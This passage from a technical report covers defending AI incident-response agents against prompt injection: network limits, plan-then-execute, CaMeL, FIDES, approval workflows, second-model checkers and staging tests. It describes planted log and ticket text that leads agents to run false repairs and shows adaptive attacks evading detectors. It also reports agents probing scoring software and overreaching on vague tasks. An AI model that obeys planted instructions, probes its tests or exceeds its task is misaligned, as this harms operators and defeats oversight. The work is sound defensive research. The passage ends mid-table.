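The published example of this second check applies only to accounts in the agents' namespace. In this architecture, the agents have no direct route to the cluster's interface, and separate tool servers make the changes using accounts in another namespace. Podala Narasimha says the checks should cover both agents and tools, so a team that copies the example needs to add the tool servers' accounts before using it.

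### Limits on outgoing connections

Blocking outgoing connections makes it harder for a hijacked agent to send data to an attacker or download the attacker's code. Podala Narasimha blocks all connections except those to the gateway, the service that runs the model, and DNS. The rules have to list outside services by name because their addresses change. Microsoft's and Google's managed Kubernetes services support such rules, but Amazon's needs extra software.

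The example policy lets the agent look up any domain name, so data can leave the network inside the names it looks up. In the attack that Hall and Engelbrecht demonstrated, a DNS record also delivered the malicious command. A company can remove most of this risk by allowing lookups only for the names the agent needs.

Network limits don't stop a hijacked agent from leaking data over a permitted connection. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox allows email, the agent can send sensitive data in a plausible-looking message. Network limits also don't prevent harmful changes over a permitted connection, as in Ghostjacking. They are therefore the weakest of these controls when used alone, but a read-only agent still needs them because it may read confidential data.

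### Fixing the plan before the agent reads

Other designs prevent untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes a complete list of tool calls based on the user's request before it reads anything else, and a program then carries out the list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss. It plans to read the calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. A planted calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can change the email's contents.

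This works well for a repair that someone has already chosen. If Ruth orders a rollback of checkout to release 430, the agent can plan to record the error rate, roll back, wait five minutes and record the rate again. Nothing it reads in the logs can add a step to that plan. But if Ruth asks why checkout is failing, the agent can't plan every query in advance, because each result affects what to look at next.

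A plan can also be a program with conditions, such as one that rolls back only if the error rate is above 5%. In CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model writes the plan in a restricted version of Python. As the plan runs, CaMeL tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against a policy. It can therefore block an email whose contents came from a confidential file, even when the plan allows emails in general. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that Python's flexibility makes these plans hard to analyse before they run, and proposes a simpler language with explicit conditions and limits on loops.

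### A reader without tools

Some model still has to read the untrusted text. In Simon Willison's dual LLM pattern, proposed in 2023, one model plans the work and calls tools but never sees untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads the text but has no tools, and ordinary software passes values between them.

The software can give the planner the name of a variable, which the planner can pass to a tool without seeing the variable's contents. Or it can require the reader to answer in a fixed type, such as yes or no, a number, or an item from a list, and show the planner that answer. For example, the planner might ask whether a log entry reports a database timeout. A yes-or-no answer can't contain a planted command, although the command can still make the answer wrong.

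Using a separate reader for each document prevents a malicious document from affecting the answers about the others. This is less useful for logs, because one attacker can write many entries, as AIOpsDoom did. If a system simply counts the readers' answers, many of those answers could be based on the attacker's entries.

Microsoft's FIDES adds labels to this design, as described by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Every message and tool result carries one label for how far the system trusts it and another for who may read it. FIDES then works as follows:

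1. A tool returns a result. If part of it is less trusted than what the planner has read so far, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner can pass the variable to a tool, have the quarantined model answer a question about it, or open it. Opening it lowers the trust label on everything the planner does afterwards.
3. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. For instance, the policy might require a trusted source for a message's recipient but allow untrusted text in the body.

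FIDES uses the confidentiality label to block a message if any recipient isn't allowed to read the data in it. With correct labels, a rule like this would have stopped the Jira attack by Waizel and colleagues, in which the agent copied internal data into a ticket that an outsider could read.

FIDES can also consider how much information an answer can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, a choice from eight services carries three bits (log₂ 8 = 3), and free text has no fixed limit. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could let a yes-or-no answer influence an important action, because one bit can't hold an instruction. But a wrong answer can still do harm. If the planner asks whether the latest release is faulty and rolls it back on a yes, an attacker only needs to make the answer yes. A designer should consider what each answer can trigger as well as how much information it carries.

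### How many tasks FIDES can still complete

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack. The table shows their results with GPT-4o. The attack counts leave out cases they judged AgentDojo had scored wrongly, and the completion rates come from runs without attacks. The averages give the four areas equal weight.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
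|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Basic agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

FIDES completed 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Costa and colleagues emphasise a gain of 8 percentage points, but that is over a basic agent under policy checks. Much of the loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty with variables. On the travel tasks, FIDES completed 41% with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a stronger OpenAI model. Both models are old by now, so the loss would probably be smaller with a current one.

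The policy checks stopped every attack, but Costa and colleagues made this easier by marking a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has to label its fields without knowing which ones an attacker will choose. The tested version also didn't restrict the quarantined model's answers to fixed types, so the results don't show how well that restriction works or what drawbacks it has.

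Other systems are designed to let the agent complete more of its tasks. According to Shah and Kathrotia, RTBAS uses a model to identify which earlier data a tool call depends on, and it stopped all targeted attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark with a small loss in completed tasks. In MetaPermit and IntentCap, a model extracts the facts about a proposed action, and fixed rules decide whether to allow it. Shah and Kathrotia warn that planted text can also target models that do this kind of extraction.

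Labels can get lost when an agent condenses its notes for later use. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests of 49 combinations of memory system and model, 48 of which kept a claim but dropped the limits on how far to trust its source. Storing a label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. An agent that learns from past incidents also needs labels stored with its memories.

### Free investigation, restricted repair

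The AIOpsDoom paper argues that defences based on policies or expected behaviour, including CaMeL, don't transfer easily to incident response. An investigation is open-ended and has many stages, so it is hard to specify in advance what the agent should do.

The FIDES experiments support this objection. Costa and colleagues separated tasks with fixed steps from tasks whose steps depend on what the agent finds. Only 5% of the office tasks were of the second kind, compared with about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. Nearly every diagnosis is also of the second kind. Many banking tasks also asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocked most of these, as intended. It would also block an agent that followed an unreviewed runbook.

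Blocking too much is also risky during an outage. Bilal and colleagues say the more common failures in AIOps include speeding up a bad repair and delaying a correct one through repeated refusals.

But the objection is much weaker for repairs than for investigations. An agent that is investigating can run any query in any order, as long as it can't change anything or send data outside. A repair usually has a known form and a few arguments, which a policy can describe. A company can therefore restrict repairs without limiting which queries the agent runs.

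To connect the two, the investigator can write a diagnosis for the engineers and fill in a form for a separate repair program. For checkout, the form might have three fields:

| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Action | One of the four catalogued actions |
| Service | One of the company's 12 services |
| Evidence | The IDs of deployment records or measurements that software can look up |

The repair program contains no language model and never reads the diagnosis. It checks that a principal or a standing order authorises the action, then endorses the arguments and makes the change with its own credentials. The program therefore enforces the rule about which text may authorise an action, even if the model doesn't follow it.

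This design would block two of AIOpsDoom's three false repairs. Adding the attacker's software source and weakening a security setting would not be in the catalogue, so the agent couldn't request them on the form. The third, going back to an older version, might be in the catalogue, so the program would have to check the deployment history for known security holes. These conclusions are inferred from the design, since neither Beurer-Kellner and colleagues nor Costa and colleagues tested an incident-response agent.

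With this split, an agent can't carry out a repair nobody planned for, even if its diagnosis is right. Takayama ran into this limit with AWS's agent. An engineer has to make unplanned repairs, which takes longer at night. Someone also has to write the catalogue and keep it up to date.

The agent also loses some ways of investigating. Engineers often test a theory by changing something, such as turning on more detailed logging or directing traffic away from one machine. A read-only investigator can't do this unless the company adds those changes to the catalogue. A form also leaves out the qualifications in a diagnosis. If the investigator writes that a restart is safe only after a backup finishes, the repair program won't wait for the backup unless the catalogue includes that condition.

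### A reference architecture for Kubernetes

Podala Narasimha's architecture, published in October 2026, combines most of these controls. It has seven layers: identity, permissions, isolation for code the agent writes, network limits, the tool gateway, protection of data and secrets, and monitoring of running programs. A governance layer spans all seven and sets how much the agent may do on its own.

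| Kind of tool | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read data | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change for review | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and merges it |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with a notification | Needs a person's approval |
| Delete something | Needs a person's approval | Needs a person's approval | Refused |

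The architecture also limits harm when there is no attacker. If the agent repeatedly fails to repair the same object, or a change doesn't improve the measurement that triggered the alarm, the software stops further attempts and hands the incident to a person.

Podala Narasimha evaluated the design by reasoning through four imagined attacks and a table that matches ten threats to the layers meant to stop them. The paper reports no measured attack success rates, delays or costs. In one imagined attack, a log line contains an instruction to free capacity by scaling checkout to zero. The reader passes its findings to the planner as quoted data, which is meant to prevent the planner from following the instruction. If the planner still proposed the change, both the gateway and the cluster's interface would reject it.

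This example favors the design because both of those layers have a rule against scaling to zero. A planted recommendation to restart a healthy service would break neither rule. In production the restart would still need a person's approval, but in development it could run automatically. Podala Narasimha acknowledges that a policy can't judge whether a permitted action is wise.

The reader also restricts its output less than one that returns only fixed types. It gives the planner a structured summary, and a planted suggestion can reach the planner through any field that accepts free text. A team that adopts the architecture can replace those fields with fixed choices wherever the planner doesn't need the wording.

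Podala Narasimha proposes testing the layers by planting attack text in a cluster's logs, tickets and tool descriptions, then counting successful attacks and completed tasks as each layer is added. Testers would also switch off the upper layers to see whether a lower one can stop the harm alone. A company can run this second check on a test cluster before giving an agent permission to make changes.

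## What a person must see before approving a command

In Podala Narasimha's architecture, most changes to production require a person's approval. Approval protects the system only if that person can tell a sound repair from one planted by an attacker, and the wait prolongs the outage whenever the repair is right. A designer therefore has to decide which actions need approval and what to show the engineer who reviews them.

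### Which actions should wait

An action rarely needs approval if the agent can undo it quickly and it affects only one copy of one service, but deleting data or changing permissions across a cluster almost always does. According to Microsoft, Azure SRE Agent's Review mode runs read-only commands immediately and waits for approval before running commands that change something. But sending data outside the company should also require approval, because nobody can take back confidential data once the agent has sent it.

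Google Cloud describes an agent whose tools each have a label, such as safe, reversible or destructive, which determines how strictly the system reviews their use. The label alone isn't enough, because an action's risk also depends on current conditions. According to Google's *AI in SRE*, draining a cell, which removes it from the load balancer so it stops receiving traffic, may be low-risk on a normal day but high-risk during a regional peak. Software should therefore check current traffic, releases in progress and other open incidents before it lets an action skip approval.

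Time pressure matters because a correct repair that waits for approval leaves customers without the service. Approval is worth the wait if:

`p × c × W > (1 − p) × D`

Here `p` is the chance that the proposed repair is wrong, `c` is the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong repair, `W` is the harm from a wrong repair, and `D` is the harm from the delay.

Suppose, for illustration, that one repair in ten is wrong and the reviewer catches half of those. The outage costs $500 a minute and approval takes ten minutes, so the cost of the delay, `D`, is $5,000. The delay matters only when the repair is right, so its expected cost is 0.9 × $5,000 = $4,500.

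| Repair | Cost if wrong | Expected saving from approval | Expected cost of delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one copy of checkout | $2,000 | $100 | $4,500 | Run under a standing order |
| Return checkout to its previous release | $60,000 | $3,000 | $4,500 | Close, but run under a standing order |
| Restore the orders database from last night's backup | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $4,500 | Wait for approval |

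With these numbers, approval is worthwhile for any repair that could cost more than $90,000. The rollback is close enough to that threshold that the decision depends on the time of day. If the outage costs only $100 a minute at night, the expected cost of the delay falls to $900 and the rollback should wait for approval.

An attacker can also make a wrong proposal much more likely by triggering the alarm and planting a repair. If half of all proposals were wrong, requiring approval for the rollback would save $15,000 and cost $2,500. Designers should set `p`, the probability of a wrong proposal, as if the incident were an attack whenever an outsider could influence the choice of repair.

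### A false repair with true details

A reviewer may approve a planted repair because much of the diagnosis is true. In the AIOpsDoom example of a false web server upgrade, the agent repeated the planted explanation for the 404 errors and correctly added that the server was running `openresty/1.15.8.1rc1`, which it had looked up itself. The version number was not in the planted text or visible to outsiders.

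Pasquini and colleagues argue that such private details make a false repair more believable to engineers and to any model that checks the agent's work. They did not test this on reviewers, but the effect is plausible. An engineer who looked up the version number would find it correct and might trust the rest of the report. However, the version number shows only what the server was running. A reviewer also needs evidence that this version caused the errors, and in this case there was none.

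### How often people approve

Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic first reported an approval rate of 93%, and later 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests were probably safe, so the rate alone doesn't show that users were careless.

The same article reports stronger evidence from an experiment. Anthropic paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers, who used Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the checkout example, the threshold for worthwhile approval would rise from $90,000 to about $331,000 if the reviewer caught only 13.6% of wrong repairs.

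The testers were not working on their own systems, so they had less to lose than an on-call engineer. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic alternative to these prompts. But in surveys, many developers also report approving actions hastily. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default.

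Showing people fewer approval prompts may reduce fatigue, but it doesn't make them judge each one better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task. Participants who had to decide on all 18 actions approved 40% of the ones that went too far. Those who saw only the ten actions that a model had escalated approved 46%. Of the actions that went too far, participants most often approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had requested the call, but it looked helpful, as a repair planted by an attacker would.

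Experts also defer to automated advice when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

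The closest study to incident response is Bono's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), in which 167 security analysts sorted suspicious emails for Microsoft. When the agent wrongly called a malicious email safe, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working without the agent. When it wrongly called a safe email malicious, the two groups did about equally well. Bono concludes that analysts gain little from reviewing the agent's "safe" verdicts. Pandey and Bhujang advise having a person review every decision not to escalate, but an analyst who sees the model's verdict first will often agree with it.

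Time pressure may make this worse, but the evidence is weak. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, most participants failed to correct a facial recognition system when it was wrong. Their accuracy on those trials fell by 44% under high time pressure and 31% under low, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### What an approval request should show

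An engineer can judge a repair only if the request includes the facts that would reveal a bad one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts usually show a command but not its effects. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, authorises whatever code is in that file. The set-up command in the 0DIN demonstration looked just as routine.

The table shows two requests for the web server upgrade from the AIOpsDoom example, adapted to an imaginary checkout service. Engineers could receive requests like these if the agent is allowed to propose repairs outside the catalogue.

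| What the engineer needs | Poor request | Good request |
|---|---|---|
| Exact command | "Upgrade the web server" | The full text of both commands: one adds a package source, the other installs the web server from it |
| What it will fetch or run | Missing | A package from a source that is not on the company's approved list, whose installation script runs with administrator rights |
| Target | "Checkout" | All six production web servers for checkout |
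| Source and author of the suggestion | Missing | An unknown visitor, in the browser field of a failed request at 02:07 |
| Independent evidence | "The server is running an outdated version, openresty 1.15.8.1rc1" | The inventory confirms the version, which has run for seven months. Nothing links it to the errors, and the company's own test purchases succeed |
| How to undo it | Missing | Uninstalling the package does not reverse what its script did. Rebuild each server from its saved image, about 20 minutes each |

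The poor request could be accurate in everything except its claim that the upgrade will help. The good request gives the engineer several reasons to refuse, and knowing who wrote the suggestion is probably reason enough.

Ordinary software has to fill in the fields of the approval request from the command itself, the log store, the inventory and the deployment history. If the model wrote them, planted text could change what the engineer sees. Software can't always tell which text led the model to propose a repair, but it can search what the agent read for the package source or release number in the command and show where each first appeared. If it can't find one of them, the request should say so.

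The approval form should show the agent's explanation last, labelled as the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that explanations can make people rely too heavily on an AI system. Explanations reduce this over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone, so each piece of evidence should link to the original record. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also helps. For a database restore, the form could ask the engineer to name the likely cause before it shows the agent's diagnosis. This takes extra time, so it suits only the few repairs that are hardest to undo.

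A configuration change should come with a diff showing the old and new lines, so that the reviewer has something specific to check. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without close review, though this is only a correlation. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented but only 3% of its permission requests. Users may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, but the gap suggests that they read plans more closely.

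### Tying an approval to one action

An approval should cover one command on one target for a short time. Otherwise the agent could obtain approval for a harmless repair and then run a different one. A separate repair program, which the agent can't alter, can enforce this in four steps:

1. The program stores the exact command and target. It downloads any script or package the command needs and computes a fingerprint of the contents.
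2. An approval page displays this stored record to an engineer with authority over the target.
3. When the engineer approves, the page issues an approval that works once, for that record only, and expires after a set time, such as ten minutes.
4. Just before running the command, the program checks that the command, the downloaded files and the state of the target are still the same. If anything has changed, it asks again.

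Suppose Ruth approves a rollback of checkout from release 431 to 430, and a colleague deploys release 432 three minutes later. The approval no longer applies, because Ruth hadn't considered what a rollback would do to the new release. If nobody answers a request before it expires, the program should page another engineer and never treat silence as consent.

"Always allow" buttons undo this protection because each click permanently widens what the agent may do, as Wang, Li and Tian (2026) note in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without an approval prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing everything. If an engineer has to approve the same restart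 on six servers, one approval request can list all six. Yan mentions Conleash, a system that similarly reuses approvals within set limits on the tool and its arguments.

The engineer should give approval somewhere the agent can't write, such as a web page or paging app with its own sign-in. A button in chat can also work if the repair program writes the message and the platform authenticates the person who clicks. A typed "yes" is riskier because it doesn't identify a command. The agent might have two requests open, or might have described one command in chat and submitted another.

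The agent must never be the one to report that its command was approved. If the repair program accepts the statement "Ruth approved this", an attacker only needs to plant text that makes the model produce that sentence. The agent also must not have access to an engineer's browser session or to a token that works on the approval page.

The same problem arises between agents. When Claude Code hands part of a job to a subagent, the main agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so the task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task at the handoff, while the system can still detect that the agent, not the user, chose it. An incident-response agent can pass the ID of an approval record to the repair program, which then looks up the record directly.

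### Approval by a second model

Because people approve so many commands, a company might let another model decide. Claude Code's auto mode does this, and blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only six that they had stopped. Its performance didn't decline over a long session, and it can respond at 3 a.m. without waking anyone. It also rarely interrupts legitimate work. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions.

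But those dangerous commands were meant to be obvious. A planted repair is harder to spot, because a rollback to a release with a security hole looks like any other rollback. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, the checker missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

Wang and colleagues also warn that an attacker who can manipulate the agent through planted text may be able to manipulate the model that judges it. Anthropic's checker is harder to manipulate because it doesn't see the tools' output or the agent's explanations, so it also can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a query result or made it up. It would have the same difficulty with a release number or a server name, so software still has to endorse those arguments.

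Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. A sensible compromise is to let the second model block an action or send it to a person, but never authorise one. When a restart falls under a standing order, the owners have already authorised it and the model is an extra check. For a database restore, the model can reject obvious mistakes before they reach the engineer, who then has fewer requests to read and more time for each.

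## Testing whether the boundary holds

A trust boundary that seems well designed can still fail because one log field is mislabeled or one tool accepts free text. To find such gaps, a team can set up a copy of the system that serves no customers, plant text where outsiders could put it, and watch what the agent does. The test must also check that the agent still obeys its principals and fixes faults, because an agent that did nothing would resist every attack.

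### A staging test with harmless commands

The planted commands in this test are markers. A marker is a small script with an ordinary name that only records that someone ran it, in a log the agent can't reach. If the agent has no shell and chooses from catalogued actions, the marker can be a restart of a dummy service. Each trial has six steps:

1. Give the agent the same model, prompt, tools and checks as in production, but with credentials that work only in staging. Block outgoing connections.
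2. Inject a real fault, such as a wrong port setting.
3. Plant the text by the route its author would use. For a log entry, send the web server a faulty request, because the logging software may shorten or reformat the text.
4. Start the agent as production would, usually with an alert.
5. Record every command the agent proposes and every command that runs. Compare the system's state before and after.
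6. Restore the system and the agent's memory from a saved copy.

If the agent proposes a marker and the repair program blocks it, the model failed but the boundary held, so the two results need separate counts. Markers also let the session continue after a failure. LogJack ended each session at the first dangerous command, so it couldn't measure what the agent would have done next.

The test needs five kinds of case:

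| Case | What the testers plant | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Open order in a log | A browser field that tells the reader to run the marker | Ignore the order and report it |
| Plausible repair in an error report | A false cause for the real fault, with the marker as the repair | Look for the cause in trusted records and don't run the marker |
| Past command in a closed ticket | An engineer's note that the marker fixed a similar fault last month | Mention it in the diagnosis at most |
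| Claim of authority in chat | A message from a guest account that Ruth, the on-call engineer, has approved the marker | Ask Ruth |
| Genuine order | A message from Ruth's own account that orders the marker | Run it once, on the target she named |

The last two cases should use the same marker and similar wording, so an agent can't pass both by always refusing that command. The team also needs trials with a fault but no planted text, and some with a false alarm, where the correct response is to change nothing.

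Testers have to decide what counts as an attack. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit that turns ordinary agent benchmarks into injection tests, counts planted text as an attack only if it is meant to cause something its author has no right to claim or decide. A job applicant may describe their own skills, even falsely, but may not state that the personnel department has approved the hire. Similarly, a customer who wrongly blames checkout for a declined card has only misinformed the agent, but one who writes that an SRE approved a restart has tried to use someone else's authority.

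Tests should start the agent with a request as vague as real ones. In *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 66.7% of banking cases when the request left the most to the agent, and in 13.9% when it specified everything. An alert that only reports failing purchases also leaves the agent to choose what to do.

Models can sometimes recognise a test, so Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) removed possible giveaways from the instructions in *Incident-Arena*, their benchmark of incident repairs. Agents may also look for the scoring system. A review of agents' actions in *InfraBench* (2026) flagged 27 as risky, and 22 of those were attempts to probe the test software. The scoring files and marker log therefore belong on a machine the agent can't reach.

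The test also needs checking. Fu and colleagues run every task once with a known correct repair, which must pass, and once with no action, which must fail. Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a failed attack is evidence of safety only if it would have been more likely to succeed against a weaker system. Testers can therefore try each planted text on a copy of the agent without its protections. If a text never affects that copy, its failure against the protected agent is no evidence that the protections work.

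### Five measures to report together

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Hijack rate | Attack trials in which the agent issued the planted command word for word, divided by all attack trials |
| Any unsafe action | Attack trials with any action outside the permitted set, divided by all attack trials |
| Unsafe actions with no attack | The same calculation for trials with closed tickets, ordinary faults and false alarms |
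| Genuine orders refused | Valid orders the agent did not carry out, divided by all valid orders |
| Incidents solved | Faults the agent repaired without other damage, divided by all faults |

Each measure is misleading on its own. An agent can have a low hijack rate and still compose dangerous commands itself, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in LogJack.

Attack trials don't measure the harm agents do when no one is attacking. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave agents routine operations tasks, such as rolling back a release, in 2,208 wordings, many of them deliberately vague. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where the agents acted, depending on the agent and model, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary. For each task, Ji and colleagues listed what the agent should change and what it must leave alone, then compared the system before and after.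 A staging test can use the same method, which doesn't need a model to judge the results.

A defence can also score well against attacks by preventing the agent from working. When Wang and colleagues tested CaMeL on everyday app tasks, no attack succeeded, but the task score without attacks fell from 82.5% to 33.7%. On command-line tasks it fell from 82.2% to zero. The number of incidents solved is an equally unreliable measure on its own. According to Fu and colleagues, the benchmark AIOpsLab passes a repair if every service is up afterwards. AIOpsDoom's false repair, which reverts to a version with a known security hole, could pass that check.

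A staging test should count requests for clarification separately from refusals, as Ji and colleagues do. If Ruth orders a rollback and the agent asks which release she means, it has delayed the repair but not refused.

### What zero hijacks in 160 trials can show

Suppose an agent issues the planted command in none of 160 trials, as Sonnet 4.6 did in LogJack. Its true hijack rate may be zero, or it may be low enough that 160 trials happened to miss it. The top of the 95% confidence interval is the rate `p` at which a result this clean would have only a 2.5% chance of occurring:

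`(1 − p)^160 = 0.025`, so `p ≈ 2.3%`

An exposure is one occasion on which the agent reads planted text. If the true rate were 2.3%, the chance of at least one hijack in 100 independent exposures would be:

`1 − (1 − 0.023)^100 ≈ 90%`

An attacker can send 100 faulty requests in a few minutes, but the agent might read many of them in one investigation, in which case they would not count as 100 independent exposures.

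The 2.3% limit also assumes that the 160 trials were independent, and they weren't. Shah ran 32 payloads five times each, and a model often responds to the same payload the same way each time, as GPT-4o did with at least two of them. Shah calculated the intervals with the Clopper–Pearson method, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes assumes independent data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that if the results within a group always agree, the whole group counts as one observation.

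A formula covers the cases in between. If testers run each text `N` times and the results have a correlation of `ρ`, each text is worth this many independent trials:

`N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)`

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 when models judged the same item ten times, so the ten answers gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Repeated runs of a planted command may be correlated differently, but the table shows how much the correlation could matter when 32 payloads are run five times each and none hijacks the agent.

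| Correlation between repeats | Independent trials | Upper limit on the hijack rate | Exposures for a 90% chance of a hijack at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 2.3% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 53 | 6.7% | 33 |
| 1 | 32 | 10.9% | 20 |

A test with no hijacks can't reveal the correlation, because every result is the same. It's safest to report both extremes, here 2.3% and 10.9%. It's also better to write more texts than to repeat the same ones. Kaur calculates that ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 independent trials without a failure, if the team accepts a 5% chance of being wrong. Ruling out 0.1% by the same standard takes about 3,000.

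Adding more fixed texts to a test still doesn't represent an attacker who learns from failure. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports on a contest in which teams could keep revising their attacks. Teams that beat a text classifier made an average of 89 submissions before their first success, and teams that beat a language model acting as judge made an average of 506. These numbers varied enormously between teams and exclude those that never succeeded, but a test of 32 fixed payloads would still stop well before either average.

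*AutoDojo* reports that when the detector PIGuard protected DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a fixed attack never succeeded, but an attack that adapted to the defence succeeded 8.2% of the time. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

A staging test therefore needs a round in which a person or a model rewrites each failed text, up to a fixed number of attempts. The report should state that limit and who or what wrote the attacks, because the result depends on both. When Wang and colleagues used a GPT model as the attacker, its success rate was only 29%, because it refused to write many of the attacks. A team that didn't notice the refusals could mistake the low rate for evidence of a strong defence.

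### Which public benchmarks fit

Public benchmarks can save a team much of this work, but each covers only part of it.

| Benchmark | Planted text | Unsafe actions with no attack | Incidents solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | No | No | Yes, if every service is up afterwards |
| SREGym | No | No | Yes, if the fault is gone and the system is healthy |
| Incident-Arena | No | Yes | Yes, including under continued traffic or after a restart |
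| SRE-Marathon | No | Yes | Yes, if the agent makes the repair while the fault is active |
| AgentDojo | Yes, in office, travel, banking and Slack tasks | No | No |
| LogJack | Yes, in cloud logs and build output | Yes | No |

The AIOpsLab benchmark has 48 tasks on live Kubernetes applications. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *SREGym* that AIOpsLab divides each incident into detection, localisation, root-cause analysis and repair, and scores each stage separately. That makes it a poor test of how well an agent resists planted text, which does the most damage when a false diagnosis leads to a harmful repair.

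AgentDojo pairs ordinary tasks with planted ones in more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), and ordinary code checks whether each attack succeeded. But it simulates its applications in memory, with no telemetry and no infrastructure to repair. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises current benchmarks, including AgentDojo, for using template attacks that aren't designed for the task.

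None of the six includes a genuine order that arrives in a chat channel alongside false ones. The closest is AgentDyn, which, according to *StepGuard* (2026), includes helpful instructions from third parties and tasks on GitHub. A team will probably have to write these cases itself, because they depend on who has authority in its company.

Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) built *SIR-Bench*, a benchmark for agents that triage security alerts, with 794 cases based on 129 real incident patterns at AWS. Their agent recognised 97.1% of real attacks and dismissed 73.4% of false alarms. The benchmark also scores whether an agent finds new evidence or only repeats the alert, but it does not measure the effect of planted text. A team could measure this by adding messages to the attackers' requests and counting how many attacks the agent then labels benign, as Pandey and Bhujang did.

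SREGym is probably the best starting point for a boundary test. It has 90 problems, gives agents their tools through MCP, and already adds unrelated disturbances to each incident, so testers could plant text in a similar way. They would also need a check for damage elsewhere, like the one in Incident-Arena, which fails any repair that exceeds its permitted scope or harms protected data.

SRE-Marathon is better for testing memory because Tian and colleagues start a fresh process every two minutes but preserve the agent's workspace. A false note saved during one fault could therefore affect how the agent handles the next. Wang and colleagues' toolkit could automate some of this testing, though they have applied it only to app, customer-service and command-line tasks.

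### Recording what led to each action

In production, nobody knows in advance which text is hostile, so the team needs records that let it work backwards from an action. For every action, the record should contain:

- the exact command, its target, the time and the result
- the order, standing order or approval behind it, and how often the agent has already used that authority
- the source, author and trust level of each text the model had read
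- the text in which each argument of the command first appeared

The program that runs the tools has to write these records to a store the agent can't change. It should take each text's source from the tool call that fetched the text, because an attacker can write a false source into a log entry. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which one planted line made a simple source check miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged.

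A log of tool calls misses much of what happens between them. Shah and Kathrotia propose recording every "state transfer", meaning any time software moves information into, out of or between the agent's stores. This happens, for example, when a tool result arrives, a summary replaces older text, the agent saves a note, or one agent hands a task to another. They compared logging methods on 240 runs, half of which contained faults such as a reused approval or a memory that had lost its source label.

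| Method | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
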